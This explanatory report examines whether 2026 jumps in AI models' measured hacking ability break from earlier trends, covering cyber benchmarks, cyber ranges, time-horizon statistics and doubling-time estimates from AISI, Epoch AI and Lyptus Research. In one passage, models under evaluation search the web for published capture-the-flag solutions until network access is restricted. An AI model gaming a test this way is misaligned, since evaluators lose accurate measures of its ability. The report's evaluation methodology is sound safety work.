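# Are jumps in AI hacking ability breaks from the trend or part of it?

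## What is the dispute, and how is AI hacking ability measured?

An AI model's offensive cyber ability is its ability to break into computer systems by finding weaknesses in software, turning them into working attacks and carrying an attack through a network. Developers and outside evaluators test frontier models (the most capable ones available at a given date) for this ability because both attackers and defenders can use it. A few organisations produce much of the public evidence. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, runs its own attack tests, often on models that are not yet public. METR, a research non-profit, devised the measure behind the best-known trend lines. Epoch AI, a research group, combines scores from many tests into an index.

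In April 2026 Anthropic announced its model Claude Mythos Preview, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 followed soon afterwards. Both scored well above the trend lines evaluators had fitted to earlier models. In a May 2026 post, *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, AISI wrote that it was unclear whether the two models were "an isolated break from existing rates of progress" or part of "a new, faster trend".

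High scores on tests of AI hacking ability can be read in three ways. On the continuation reading, the old trend still holds and the high scores are part of the ordinary scatter of models around a fitted line. On the one-off jump reading, ability rose once and then went on growing at the old rate. On the faster trend reading, the growth rate itself went up. All three can fit a surprising score when it first comes out, but later models help tell them apart. Their scores should fall back towards the old line if the trend continued, stay a constant distance above it if there was a one-off jump, and pull further away from it if the trend became faster.

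For a forecaster, a one-off jump brings every later milestone forward by the same number of months, while a faster trend brings each milestone forward by more than the one before. Defenders have to plan around the same difference. In its assessment of the threat to 2027, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) judged that keeping pace with frontier AI will almost certainly be critical to cyber resilience for the decade to come. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reported that by December 2026 the NCSC's advice was to deal with vulnerabilities within hours rather than days.

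AISI's tone had also changed by then. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI as seeing "currently no evidence" that the acceleration since April would slow down. Finding no evidence of a slowdown is weaker than measuring a new rate.

### What hacking ability consists of

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) distinguishes two easily confused skills, both of which an attacker needs. Vulnerability discovery means finding a weakness in software, for instance by searching a codebase. Exploit development means turning a known weakness into a working attack, such as one that crashes the program or lets the attacker run code on the machine.

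Even then, the attacker may control only one machine. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, a full attack on an organisation involves chaining dozens of steps across several machines and parts of a network, which takes human experts many hours, days or weeks. This kind of multi-step network attack requires planning and recovering from dead ends, so a model could be good at writing exploits and still fail at it.

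These abilities may not improve together, so it matters which one a chart measures. The roughly fifteen benchmarks (standard tests with a common scoring rule) that Epoch AI collected mostly measure how well models build exploits. Epoch AI knew of no benchmark for finding vulnerabilities in source code on which the best models still had room to improve. A jump on a typical chart of "cyber capability" is therefore good evidence about exploit development, some evidence about network attack, and poor evidence about vulnerability discovery.

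### The kinds of test

The oldest standard test is the capture-the-flag task, a self-contained security puzzle in which the model breaks into a target and retrieves a hidden string, the "flag". Human hackers compete on the same sort of puzzle, so evaluators have a ready supply of tasks and sometimes human solving times. Stanford CRFM's *Cybench* (2024) gathered 40 professional-level tasks of this kind, the hardest of which had taken human teams 24 hours and 54 minutes. AISI sorts its own tasks into four levels, from "technical non-expert" to "expert". Its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* explains that the levels reflect the skill and experience a human would need, with the top one meant for people with more than ten years in the field. Scoring is easy because the model either produces the flag or doesn't. But each puzzle tests a specific skill in isolation, which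 AISI acknowledges is true even at its expert level.

Exploit benchmarks replace the puzzle with real software. Usually the model receives a known vulnerability and has to build the attack. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), from the US standards agency, describes one of them, ExploitBench, as a measure of a model's ability to develop "end-to-end exploits given a vulnerability". The rules differ a good deal from one benchmark to the next, as Epoch AI's descriptions of five of them show:

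| Benchmark | Targets | What earns the score |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | 1,507 historical vulnerabilities | A crash that does not also occur in the patched version of the software |
| CVE-Bench | 40 web applications with known vulnerabilities | Any one of eight attack outcomes, all or nothing |
| ExploitBench | 41 vulnerabilities in V8, a JavaScript engine | Steps on a ladder of 16 capabilities, with the usual protections on |
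| ExploitGym | 898 vulnerabilities in V8, the Linux kernel and other programs | Running arbitrary code, all or nothing, with the usual protections off |
| SCONE-Bench | 405 smart contracts (programs on the Ethereum blockchain) that attackers exploited between 2020 and 2025 | Both finding the weakness and exploiting it |

So a score of 40% on one of these tests has no fixed relation to 40% on another. The highest achievable score can also be uncertain. ExploitGym's creators told Epoch AI that perhaps 60–70% of its vulnerabilities permit the required kind of attack, so Epoch AI treats 65% as full marks.

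Of the tests of AI hacking ability, cyber ranges come closest to a whole attack. AISI describes them as simulated networks of machines, services and vulnerabilities, which experts arrange into an attack chain that starts once the intruder has access to the network. AISI's range "The Last Ones" imitates a company network and has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that a human would need about 20 hours to complete it. Evaluators can report the average number of steps a model completes or the number of attempts that reach the end. These measures can give different impressions, because a model may complete most of the chain every time but never finish it. AISI's second range, "Cooling Tower", focuses on operational technology, the systems that run industrial equipment.

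Companies have built similar tests. OpenAI has 15 internal ranges, and Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* tests whether a model can plan and carry out a multi-stage operation under constraints and recover from wrong assumptions about the situation.

The early AISI ranges had no active defenders or defensive tools, and models were not penalised for setting off alerts. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a harder range with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted route to a break-in, though The Jakarta Post notes that this network also had no human defence team. Success on these ranges shows that a model can complete an attack when nobody is actively defending the network, but not how it would fare against a competent security team.

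The last kind of measure is an index, which combines several tests into one score. Any single test covers only a limited range of difficulty. Weak models all score near zero on a hard test, and strong models all score near the maximum on an easy one, which is called saturation. Epoch AI's Cyber-ECI addresses this by combining about fifteen benchmarks into one score per model. It adapts the general Epoch Capabilities Index, which draws on item-response theory, the statistics behind many school examinations. The method takes the models' scores on each test and estimates the ability of each model and the difficulty of each test together. But as Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the resulting number has no natural meaning outside the index. A reader can see that one model is ten points above another without knowing what it can do that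 the other can't.

Nearly all of these tests measure only attack ability. Only one benchmark in Epoch AI's collection, Microsoft's CTI-REALM, is explicitly about defence. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* also criticises capture-the-flag tests for leaving out whatever help AI gives to defenders. A steep rise in these scores reflects a rise in attack ability, but the balance between attackers and defenders could shift by less.

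### What the model has to work with

A model's score on the same test can vary considerably with the test conditions. One condition is the token budget, which limits how much text the model may process and produce on one attempt and roughly measures how much computation the evaluator allows. (A token is a short chunk of text, often part of a word.) AISI allows 2.5 million tokens per task when it computes trends, but up to 50 million on its harder capture-the-flag tasks and 100 million on its ranges, where Mythos Preview was still making progress at the limit.

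Results also depend on the scaffold, the software around a model that lets it use tools and work in many steps. A bare language model only produces text. The scaffold runs the model's commands, returns the results and keeps the loop going, so evaluators are testing an agent made of both. AISI keeps a simple scaffold and a low token cap so that results stay comparable over the years, and it accepts that this understates what the newest models can do. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR first tries each model on a small set of practice tasks, picks a scaffold that suits it and later checks whether the token budget was sufficient. AISI's approach is better for comparing models under equal conditions, and METR's is better for finding out what a model can do. A trend line drawn through one kind of result shouldn't be extended with the other.

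Scores also depend on how many attempts a model gets. Many of the benchmarks report the success rate on a single attempt, whereas OpenAI reports its ranges as best-of-16, which is far easier to pass because only one of the 16 attempts has to succeed.

Results published under one model name can also come from different checkpoints, which are versions of the model saved at different points in its training. Evaluators sometimes receive an early one. Public results for Mythos Preview come from at least two checkpoints, an early internal one and the stronger one that selected partners received in April. Epoch AI thinks some of the early disagreement over whether Mythos Preview was any better than GPT-5.5 arose because some people were comparing GPT-5.5 with the weaker checkpoint.

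### The time-horizon method

Benchmark percentages are poorly suited to tracking long trends, because models eventually score near the maximum on a test and their scores on its replacement aren't directly comparable. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), a METR paper, instead measures a model by the length of the tasks it can complete, where length is the time a human expert needs. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds at a stated rate, usually 50% or 80%.

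Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software, and timed skilled professionals attempting most of them. They defined each task's length as the geometric mean of the successful times, and used researchers' estimates for 21 tasks that nobody had timed. They then ran each model on each task about eight times and recorded every run as a success or a failure.

The third step turns those successes and failures into a curve. Longer tasks are generally harder for models, so the success rate falls as human time rises. Kwa and colleagues fitted a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that runs from near-certain success to near-certain failure, against the logarithm of human time. In their model the probability p of success on a task of length t is

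p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where the fit supplies two numbers for each model. β sets how sharply success drops off with length. h is the 50% horizon, since a task with t equal to h gives p = 1/2. The 80% horizon is the length at which the same curve passes through 0.8, and it is always shorter. In the original study it was four to six times shorter.

In an invented example, an evaluator has three batches of tasks, which take experts 15 minutes, one hour and four hours. A model succeeds in 80% of its runs on the 15-minute batch, 50% on the one-hour batch and 20% on the four-hour batch. With h at one hour and β at 1, the formula reproduces all three figures exactly, though real data never fit this well. The model's 50% horizon is one hour and its 80% horizon is 15 minutes.

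Finally, the evaluator plots the horizons of successive frontier models against their release dates and fits an exponential curve, which is a straight line when the horizons are on a logarithmic scale. The line's slope gives the doubling time, the number of months the frontier horizon takes to double. Suppose our invented model came out in month 0, and its successors in months 10 and 20 had 80% horizons of 30 minutes and one hour. The doubling time is ten months, and the line predicts two hours for month 30. Now suppose the model released in month 30 has an 80% horizon of four hours. If the old trend continues, the frontier horizon in month 40 should be near four hours. After a one-off jump, it should be near eight. If the doubling time has dropped to five months, it should be near sixteen.

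Others soon applied the method to cybersecurity. *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity* (2025) used it on five cyber benchmarks, with tasks from half a second to 25 hours long. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, worked with ten professional security experts, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. AISI uses its "narrow cyber suite", a set of self-contained tasks in areas such as web exploitation. It timed human experts on over a third of these tasks and relies on expert estimates for the rest.

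AISI estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5, an earlier Anthropic model, would succeed 80% of the time at cyber tasks that take human experts 16 minutes. The estimate applies to AISI's own setup, with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task, and to tasks that resemble those in its suite. A bigger token budget would probably lengthen this 16-minute horizon, and a 50% success threshold certainly would. A different mix of tasks could lengthen or shorten it.

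The 16 minutes is how long the task takes a person, not how long the model works. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An 80% horizon describes the average success rate across tasks of that length, and the model's chance of success can vary widely from one task to another. For example, METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, close to GPT-5's 50% horizon, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

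METR doesn't count work as a long task if it splits easily into independent pieces, such as a thousand one-hour problems or a search for a few items in a huge amount of material. The search for vulnerabilities in a large codebase can often be split this way, with many searchers checking different parts at once. Time horizons, like the benchmarks, are therefore likely to measure exploit development and sustained attacks better than they measure vulnerability discovery.

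The time-horizon scale may also be uneven. Kwa and colleagues trust the slope of their trend more than the horizon of any particular model, because a batch of tasks that happens to be easy raises all the models' horizons together. That helps less in a dispute over the newest one or two models, whose horizons depend on the few longest tasks in a suite. Nguyen and Fithian reanalyzed METR's data, by then 228 tasks and 26 models, without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time humans need. They found that difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes and climbs fairly steadily elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. A model that crosses such a flat stretch will show a large jump in its time horizon after only a modest gain in ability. Nguyen and Fithian don't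 contest the exponential growth itself, and they studied METR's software tasks, so a cyber suite may have its flat stretch elsewhere or have none.

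## What would count as a break from trend?

To call a result a break from trend, we need to know what score to expect from the trend and how far the model's score could differ from that by chance. People who agree on every test result can still disagree about both.

Time horizons are convenient for defining a break because they have grown roughly exponentially, so their logarithm climbs in a roughly straight line. Let y be the base-2 logarithm of a model's time horizon, so that one unit of y is one doubling. Let m be the model's release date, in months from some starting point, and D the doubling time in months. The three readings of a high score then become three equations:

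- Ordinary scatter: y = a + m/D + e
- One-off jump: y = a + m/D + J + e, for every model from the break onward
- Faster trend: y = a + m/D + c(m − k) + e, for every model released after month k

The constant a sets the height of the line. The term e is each model's deviation. Models deviate partly because some suit the tasks better than others of the same date, and partly because the measurement is imprecise. J is the size of the jump in doublings. In the last equation, k is the month progress sped up and c is the extra growth in doublings per month.

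If a high score is ordinary scatter, the next model should fall on the old trend line on average. After a one-off jump, it should be J doublings above the line, and if the trend has become faster, the gap should grow by c doublings each month. Deviations from the trend aren't fully independent, because a developer's successive models share data and training methods. Two high scores in a row from one company are therefore weaker evidence of a lasting change than two from rival companies.

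A faster trend can't by itself put a model far above the line on the day the trend changes, because the extra term is zero at m = k. If a model first appears well above the line, the explanation must include a jump, an unusually large e, or a speed-up that began months before anyone noticed it.

A jump can also come with a faster trend. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares how well eight curves fit four measures of AI ability, none specific to hacking. On three of the four, the best fit was two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering) and one for the rest. The reasoning models started higher and then improved two to three times as fast. Several smoothly steepening curves fit nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate.

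"The next model" is also ambiguous, because it could mean the next model released or the next one to set a record. Most trend charts plot only record-setting models, so they can't show a decline. If one model lands far above the trend line by luck, the chart stays flat until the old trend catches up, and the models released in the meantime don't appear on it.

A commenter on *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Mythos Preview, quotes figures from Anthropic's own index of general ability. Mythos Preview scored about 5.8 points above the line through earlier Anthropic models. Claude Opus 4.7, released later, scored only 1.0 above it, within the trend's normal error. Opus 4.7 scored below Mythos Preview, so it did not change the frontier. Its score fits ordinary scatter but is weak evidence of it, because a company may release a less capable model for reasons such as cost.

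In other technologies, the best performance to date often advances in steps. M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026), in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, tracked 29 performance measures of electronic components using a database of about 1.74 million product records. They counted a year as a substantial advance if the best performance to date rose more than 1.26-fold. Most runs of such years (77.8%) lasted only one year. In three-year windows that began with an advance, the first year accounted for an average of 79.3% of the total gain, though this is partly because the windows were chosen to start with an advance. A steady long-run growth rate can therefore consist of jumps with pauses between them. If AI hacking ability grows this way, one jump followed by a pause would be a continuation of the old trend.

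### Months ahead of trend

A gap in doublings is easier to interpret as a length of time. If the line predicts one horizon and the evaluator measures another, the gap is log2(measured) − log2(predicted), which equals log2(measured / predicted). The old trend needs D months for each doubling, so

months ahead of trend = D × log2(measured horizon / predicted horizon)

A result on the line is zero months ahead, and a model with twice the predicted horizon is one doubling time ahead.

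The illustrative example below uses one real measurement, AISI's 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and assumes that it lies exactly on the trend line. Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 on 29 September 2025 and gave selected partners Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, about 6.2 months later. For the April date, the example uses an invented measurement of two hours, not a real model's result. The two doubling times are AISI's estimates from February 2026 (4.7 months) and November 2025 (8 months).

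| Doubling time | Predicted horizon, 7 April 2026 | Invented result / prediction | Months ahead of trend | When the line reaches two hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.7 months | about 40 minutes | 3.0 | 4.7 × 1.58 = about 7 | mid-November 2026 |
| 8 months | about 27.5 minutes | 4.4 | 8 × 2.13 = about 17 | early September 2027 |

The number of months ahead of trend, in the last column, is roughly how long the record should stand if the high score was pure luck and the old trend continues.

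For a model released in late August 2026, one doubling time after April on the 4.7-month trend, the forecast is about 80 minutes if April's result was ordinary scatter, four hours if it was a one-off jump, and nine hours if the trend has become faster. The nine-hour forecast assumes that progress sped up just after Sonnet 4.5, with a doubling time of about 2.1 months, the rate needed to get from 16 minutes to two hours by April.

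When an index rises in a straight line, dividing the gap in points by the trend's monthly rise converts it to months. Anthropic's trend for general ability rose about 13.6 points a year, so Mythos Preview's 5.8-point gap comes to about five months.

### The choice of baseline

The invented model's lead more than doubles when the baseline changes, even though the model is the same in both rows of the table. A slower baseline predicts a shorter horizon, so the model is more doublings ahead, and each doubling also represents more months. In this example, each extra month in the assumed doubling time adds about 2.9 months to the lead. If the doubling time were 2.1 months, there would be no lead.

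The February estimate is the fairer baseline for an April result, because AISI had by then replaced its 8-month estimate. The additional ten months in the second row therefore come from an acceleration AISI had already found. The slower line is still useful for showing how far the world had moved from what a planner would have expected in November. An analyst should fit either line without the model in question, because a very high last point pulls the line up and shrinks its own gap. AISI calls its exponential an imperfect model and "not a future prediction", so a large gap doesn't mean an AISI forecast failed.

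The lead also depends on where the trend line is placed. If Sonnet 4.5 was slightly weak for its release date and the true line passed through 20 minutes then, the lead on the 4.7-month baseline would drop from about 7.4 months to 5.9.

The shape of the trend line can matter even more. The research group AI Impacts searched the history of technology for sudden leaps, including in the size of ships. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last updated in 2020) estimates that the SS Great Eastern, an enormous nineteenth-century steamship, was around 400 years ahead of an exponential trend based on the Royal Navy's largest warships. But the warship data also fit a hyperbola, a curve that steepens towards infinity at a finite date, and the ship was 11 or 13 years ahead of that curve.

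Anyone who claims an acceleration also has to say when it began. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports that growth on Anthropic's general index rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86, with the break placed at the company's model Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic tried several starting points, and *Overview*, a summary of the document it published with Mythos Preview, gives factors from 1.86 to 4.3 depending on which was used. When the break comes late in the series, only a few models determine the second slope, and one high score can dominate it.

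Whether a jump counts as a break also depends on what the horizontal axis measures. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) points to a strong correlation between AI capabilities and the computation that goes into them. If a developer suddenly spent far more computation on a model, the result might be well above the trend over time but still on the trend for computation. Defenders who need to know when to be ready care about the trend over time, while someone trying to explain a jump would want to see both.

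### The choice of scale

A trend that is straight on one vertical axis can bend on another. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives an equation that shows why. It relates a model's score on a test to the model's ability C and the test's difficulty B:

score = σ(α(C − B))

Here σ is the S-shaped logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x), and α depends on how widely the tasks vary in difficulty. When ability equals difficulty, the model scores 50%.

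Suppose α is 1 and ability rises by exactly one point with each new model, starting three points below the test's difficulty. The first seven models score 5%, 12%, 27%, 50%, 73%, 88% and 95%. On a chart of raw scores, progress seems to speed up until the score reaches 50% and then slow down, although ability grew at a constant rate.

Converting scores to log-odds removes this bend. The log-odds of a score p are ln(p/(1 − p)), and for the seven models they run from −3 to 3 in equal steps. The time-horizon formula similarly gives a model with horizon h log-odds of β(ln h − ln t) on tasks of length t, so its log-odds rise linearly with ln h. Progress that is steady in index points is therefore also steady in log-odds and log time, as long as the logistic curve fits and β stays the same from model to model. On an axis of plain minutes, each doubling adds as much as all earlier progress combined,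 so every new model on an ordinary exponential trend looks like a jump.

Analysts have misread raw scores in this way. The blog post *more on progress in image recognition* (2017) corrects its author's earlier claim that the field was slowing down. Yearly gains in percentage accuracy had been shrinking, but this was inevitable as accuracy approached 100%. The author came to think the logarithm of the error rate was a more meaningful measure.

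The size of a jump also depends on the scale used to measure it. The neural network AlexNet mislabelled 16.4% of the images in a 2012 competition, when every entry in the two previous years had mislabelled at least 25%. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* puts it 3 years ahead of trend on the raw error rate, 4 years ahead on the logarithm of the error rate and 6 years ahead on its reciprocal. Two earlier years of data are too few to show on which scale the trend had been a straight line.

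The date of a break can also depend on the measure. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that progress on its general index sped up by 90% in April 2024, while progress on METR's time horizons sped up by 40% in October 2024. The two measures differ in their tasks as well as their scales, so scale may explain only part of the difference.

A jump in a raw score can come from a single narrow skill. *AI benchmarking has a y axis problem* gives the example of a 20-point rise on FrontierMath, a set of 300 hard mathematics problems. The model may have become much better at mathematics, or it may have learned one technique that solves 60 similar problems. The total score would be the same in both cases, so someone has to check which problems the model solved.

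Log time is the natural scale to start with for hacking ability, since AISI's trend was close to straight on it before April 2026. It can still distort the trend, as Nguyen and Fithian's flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes showed for software tasks. A gap that also appears in index points is more convincing, though less so if the index uses the same tests. More generally, *AI benchmarking has a y axis problem* suggests that twenty benchmarks showing one trend might be worth about three independent pieces of evidence.

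### How large a gap makes a discontinuity?

AI Impacts defines a discontinuity as abrupt progress far above what extrapolation would predict, and measures it by how many years early the progress came. Its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives the example of a quantity that had been growing by 2 units a year and stood at 600 five years ago. A new invention has now raised it to 800. That is 100 years of progress at the old rate in 5 years, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

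The months-ahead formula is the same calculation for exponential growth. In the illustrative example, going from 16 minutes to two hours would take 13.7 months at the February pace. It took 6.2 months, so it was about 7 months ahead. Because the calculation subtracts the time that has passed, a long pause followed by a catch-up doesn't count as a discontinuity on either measure.

AI Impacts calls a discontinuity moderate if it is at least 10 years ahead of the previous trend, and large if it is at least 100 years ahead. It calls a discontinuity "robust" when a researcher judges that the new point clearly departs from a well-established trend, since a departure from a vague or noisy trend is less remarkable. Across 38 historical trends, it found 88 discontinuities of at least ten years, of which only 20 were robust. It had picked trends that looked likely to contain leaps, so these counts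 overstate how common leaps are in technology generally.

Seven months and seventeen months are both far below the ten-year cut-off. AlexNet also falls below it on all three scales, and no chess program reached it between 1984 and 2018. But a fixed number of years represents far more progress in a fast-growing field. With a doubling time of 4.7 months, ten years of progress is about 25 doublings, or growth by a factor of nearly 50 million. A model ten years ahead of the 40-minute prediction would have a horizon of more than 3,000 years, which no suite of human-timed tasks could measure.

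At the other extreme, book production in western Europe doubled every 104 years before the printing press, so a "large" discontinuity of a century would have been less than one doubling. The invented AI result is three times its prediction, which is a bigger departure proportionally, but it is only seven months ahead of trend. This is a good reason for AI forecasters to measure departures in months and report the ratio as well.

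Another standard compares the gap with the usual scatter. The size of that scatter for cyber tests is uncertain, so two invented values serve here. If a typical model lands within a factor of 1.5 of the line, two standard deviations (a common cut-off for an unusual result) is a factor of 2.25. If the typical factor is 2, the cut-off is 4. Against the 4.7-month line, the two-hour result then fares as follows:

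| Standard | What a result needs | The invented two-hour result |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, moderate discontinuity | At least 10 years ahead of trend | Fails, at 7 months |
| M'Hamdi and Jeong, substantial advance | More than 1.26 times the previous year's record | Passes, as would a 40-minute result exactly on the line |
| Two standard deviations, typical factor 1.5 | More than 2.25 times the prediction | Passes, at 3 times |
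| Two standard deviations, typical factor 2 | More than 4 times the prediction | Fails, at 3 times |

With the 8-month baseline, the result is 4.4 times the prediction and also passes the last test. The scatter standard is the most useful of these for the cyber dispute because it shows whether the old trend and its normal variation can explain the score. Applying it properly requires statistical tests and enough earlier models to estimate the scatter.

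Real results can also count as a break under one standard but not another. On its cyber index, Epoch AI put Mythos Preview about 7 months ahead of trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. The whole interval is above zero, which supports calling the result a break, but even its upper end is only about a tenth of AI Impacts' cut-off. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* found no convincing reason to expect large discontinuities more often in AI than in other technologies. That view is compatible with a jump of several months or even several years.

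A "discontinuity" can also be either a single jump or the start of faster progress. AI Impacts generally keeps the old growth rate as its baseline after one surprising point and adopts a faster one only after two in a row, so it may record the start of a faster trend as one or two discontinuities. In 1987, for example, a new material raised the highest temperature at which any known substance conducts electricity without resistance, putting it 140 years ahead of the earlier trend. AI Impacts also links this discontinuity to an increase in the rate of progress from 0.41 to 5.7 degrees a year.

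### Breaks and surprises

A result can surprise someone without being a break from trend, because surprise depends on what that person expected, while a break depends on the data and the chosen line. Someone who heard about Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes in September 2025 and then stopped following the subject might be astonished by a 40-minute horizon in April 2026, although it lies exactly on the 4.7-month line. It might also surprise a planner who still relied on the 8-month estimate, because it comes more than four months earlier than that estimate implies.

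Milestones can also make steady progress look like a break from trend. The first complete attack on a cyber range makes news, but it may require only a small improvement over a model that nearly finished.

People with the right knowledge can sometimes expect a break. AI Impacts scores the first intercontinental ballistic missile, in 1957, as about 500 years ahead of trend in the speed of carrying a weapon across the Atlantic. An unpowered missile has to travel at thousands of knots to get that far, while the fastest earlier aircraft in the record managed 288. An engineer who knew that rockets were gaining range could have predicted a huge jump in speed as soon as one crossed the ocean. In AI, a developer's staff can watch a model improve from one checkpoint to the next, while most outsiders see only the finished release. Outsiders' surprise is therefore poor evidence of a break unless they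 wrote down beforehand what score they expected and by when.

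## What trend did cyber tests show before April 2026?

Before Claude Mythos Preview came out, Sean Peters, Lyptus Research and AISI all estimated how fast AI hacking ability was growing, with doubling times ranging from 4.7 to 9.8 months. Over a year, a horizon grows almost sixfold at the faster rate and little more than doubles at the slower one. Much of the spread comes from when each trend line starts, because progress seems to have sped up around late 2024, when the first reasoning models came out. If that speed-up is real, April's results would have to be higher to count as a break from the trend.

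### Peters's first estimate

Peters, a software engineer, shared his results in June 2025 and paid for the work himself. *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity* applies METR's method to 552 tasks from five benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Human time per task | Source of the human times |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyBashBench | 200 | 1 to 30 seconds | Peters's estimates, anchored on tasks completed by hand |
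| NL2Bash | 162 | 4 seconds to 4 minutes | Estimates made with AI help |
| InterCode-CTF | 100 | 10 seconds to 10 minutes | Estimates made with AI help |
| NYUCTF | 50 | 2 minutes to 6 hours | Estimates made with AI help |
| Cybench | 40 | 2 minutes to 25 hours | First correct solution in the original competition |

The first two benchmarks test whether a model can write terminal commands, which attackers use all the time but aren't attacks in themselves. The other three consist of capture-the-flag tasks, ranging from introductory puzzles for students to problems from international competitions. In this study, a weak model's horizon therefore mostly reflects how well it writes commands, while a stronger model's depends more on solving puzzles.

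Each model had one attempt per task. On the puzzles it could make at most 15 or 25 tool calls (single actions, such as running a command), a tight limit for work that can take a person hours. Peters tested nine models and fitted the trend to the seven he counted as state of the art: GPT-2, GPT-3, GPT-3.5, two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The fit includes no models released between March 2022 and June 2024, partly because developers had withdrawn older models such as GPT-4.

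Peters found a doubling time of about 5 months and a 50% horizon of about 6 minutes for the best models. The exponential curve had an R² of 0.94, where 1 would be a perfect fit. The small model o4-mini scored slightly ahead of o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Peters attributed this to chance, since each model tried each task once and few tasks were longer than ten minutes.

The six-minute horizon was about a tenth of the one METR had found for software tasks. Part of the gap may come from the human times used to measure task length. Cybench uses the time of the first team to solve each puzzle, and those teams are among the best in the world. In the comments on *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity*, Peters agreed that this could be a significant cause, because he had relied mainly on those times to estimate times for the other puzzles. A hard puzzle that people solve very quickly counts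 as a short task, so a model gets little credit for solving it. GPT-2 and GPT-3 solved no puzzles, so this error would mainly shrink the horizons of newer models. Correcting it would make the doubling time shorter than five months.

Contamination could bias the results in the opposite direction. Models may have seen public puzzles and their solutions during training, and newer models have had more chances to see them. Peters was nearly certain that many of his tasks were in the training data, and he cited research in which contamination raised scores by up to 14 percentage points on some tasks and not at all on others. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* raises the same problem with Cybench, and Irregular keeps its own "Atomic Tasks" private to limit it. Peters also caught several models searching the web for published solutions before he restricted their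 network access.

### Lyptus Research's extension

Peters later founded Lyptus Research and extended the study with Jack Payne. In an update on their plans, Peters noted that all the longer tasks in the first study had been competition puzzles. They planned to add vulnerabilities in real software, run each model three to five times per task and pay for professional time estimates.

The update also lists results published in the meantime. In August 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 40% on CVE-Bench and 27% on the company's internal capture-the-flag tasks. By November, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had scored 80% and 76%. These are big gains for three months, but both cross the middle of the range, where raw scores rise fastest. The rise from 27% to 76% is about 2.15 in log-odds. The same log-odds gain from 5% would have reached only 31%.

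Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) reported the results of Lyptus's extension in *Import AI 452* on 6 April 2026, the day before selected partners received Mythos Preview, so they show what an outsider could have known beforehand. Lyptus used 291 tasks from seven benchmarks, the original five plus CVE-Bench and CyberGym, and ten security experts calibrated the time estimates. It tested fifteen models, from GPT-2 to Claude Sonnet 4.6. The token budget was two million, according to The Decoder.

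Lyptus found that the 50% horizon doubled every 9.8 months across frontier models released since 2019, and every 5.7 months across those released since 2024. The two newest frontier models, OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, had horizons of 3.1 and 3.2 hours, above both trend lines. Two high scores from rival companies are stronger evidence than two from the same company. Both models were presumably also included in the data used to fit the trend lines, which would make their lead look smaller than it was. Even before Mythos Preview, there were signs that the doubling time might be shorter than 5.7 months.

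Lyptus also compared open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with the best closed models. GLM-5, the newest open-weight model it tested, was 5.7 months behind. Horizons on the recent trend doubled every 5.7 months, so GLM-5's horizon was about half the trend's value for the best closed models. AISI had found a gap of 6 to 10 months in its internal evaluations during 2025.

Joel Becker of METR assessed the study in comments on Lyptus Research's funding request, *An early-stage AI safety research group based in Sydney, Australia*. He called the human time estimates reasonable, which he said was rarer than one might think, and thought the work compared favourably with AISI's. Becker had a stake in the study because he had recommended the two grants, worth $73,000 in total, that paid for most of it. His main reservation was that the newest models would probably saturate the tasks.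 Peters agreed that they would with larger token budgets, and a rerun of GPT-5.3 Codex with ten million tokens did give a much longer time horizon. Peters also wrote that the acceleration had surprised him.

### AISI's narrow suite

AISI built its series on its narrow cyber suite and has human timings for over a third of the tasks. The suite covers web exploitation and other skills, such as reverse engineering (working out how a program functions from its finished form). The longest task takes an expert 12 hours, but only six tasks take eight hours or more, and AISI has few human timings for those six. These long tasks are a small minority of the suite, since AISI used 70 tasks from it in one comparison of open and closed models.

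AISI fits its trend only to the most capable models at each date and reports the 80% horizon, with a cap of 2.5 million tokens per task. It estimates the uncertainty in each model's horizon with a bootstrap, which means it draws 1,000 new samples from the real tasks and runs, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the horizon for each sample. The spread of the results shows how much the horizon depends on the particular tasks and runs.

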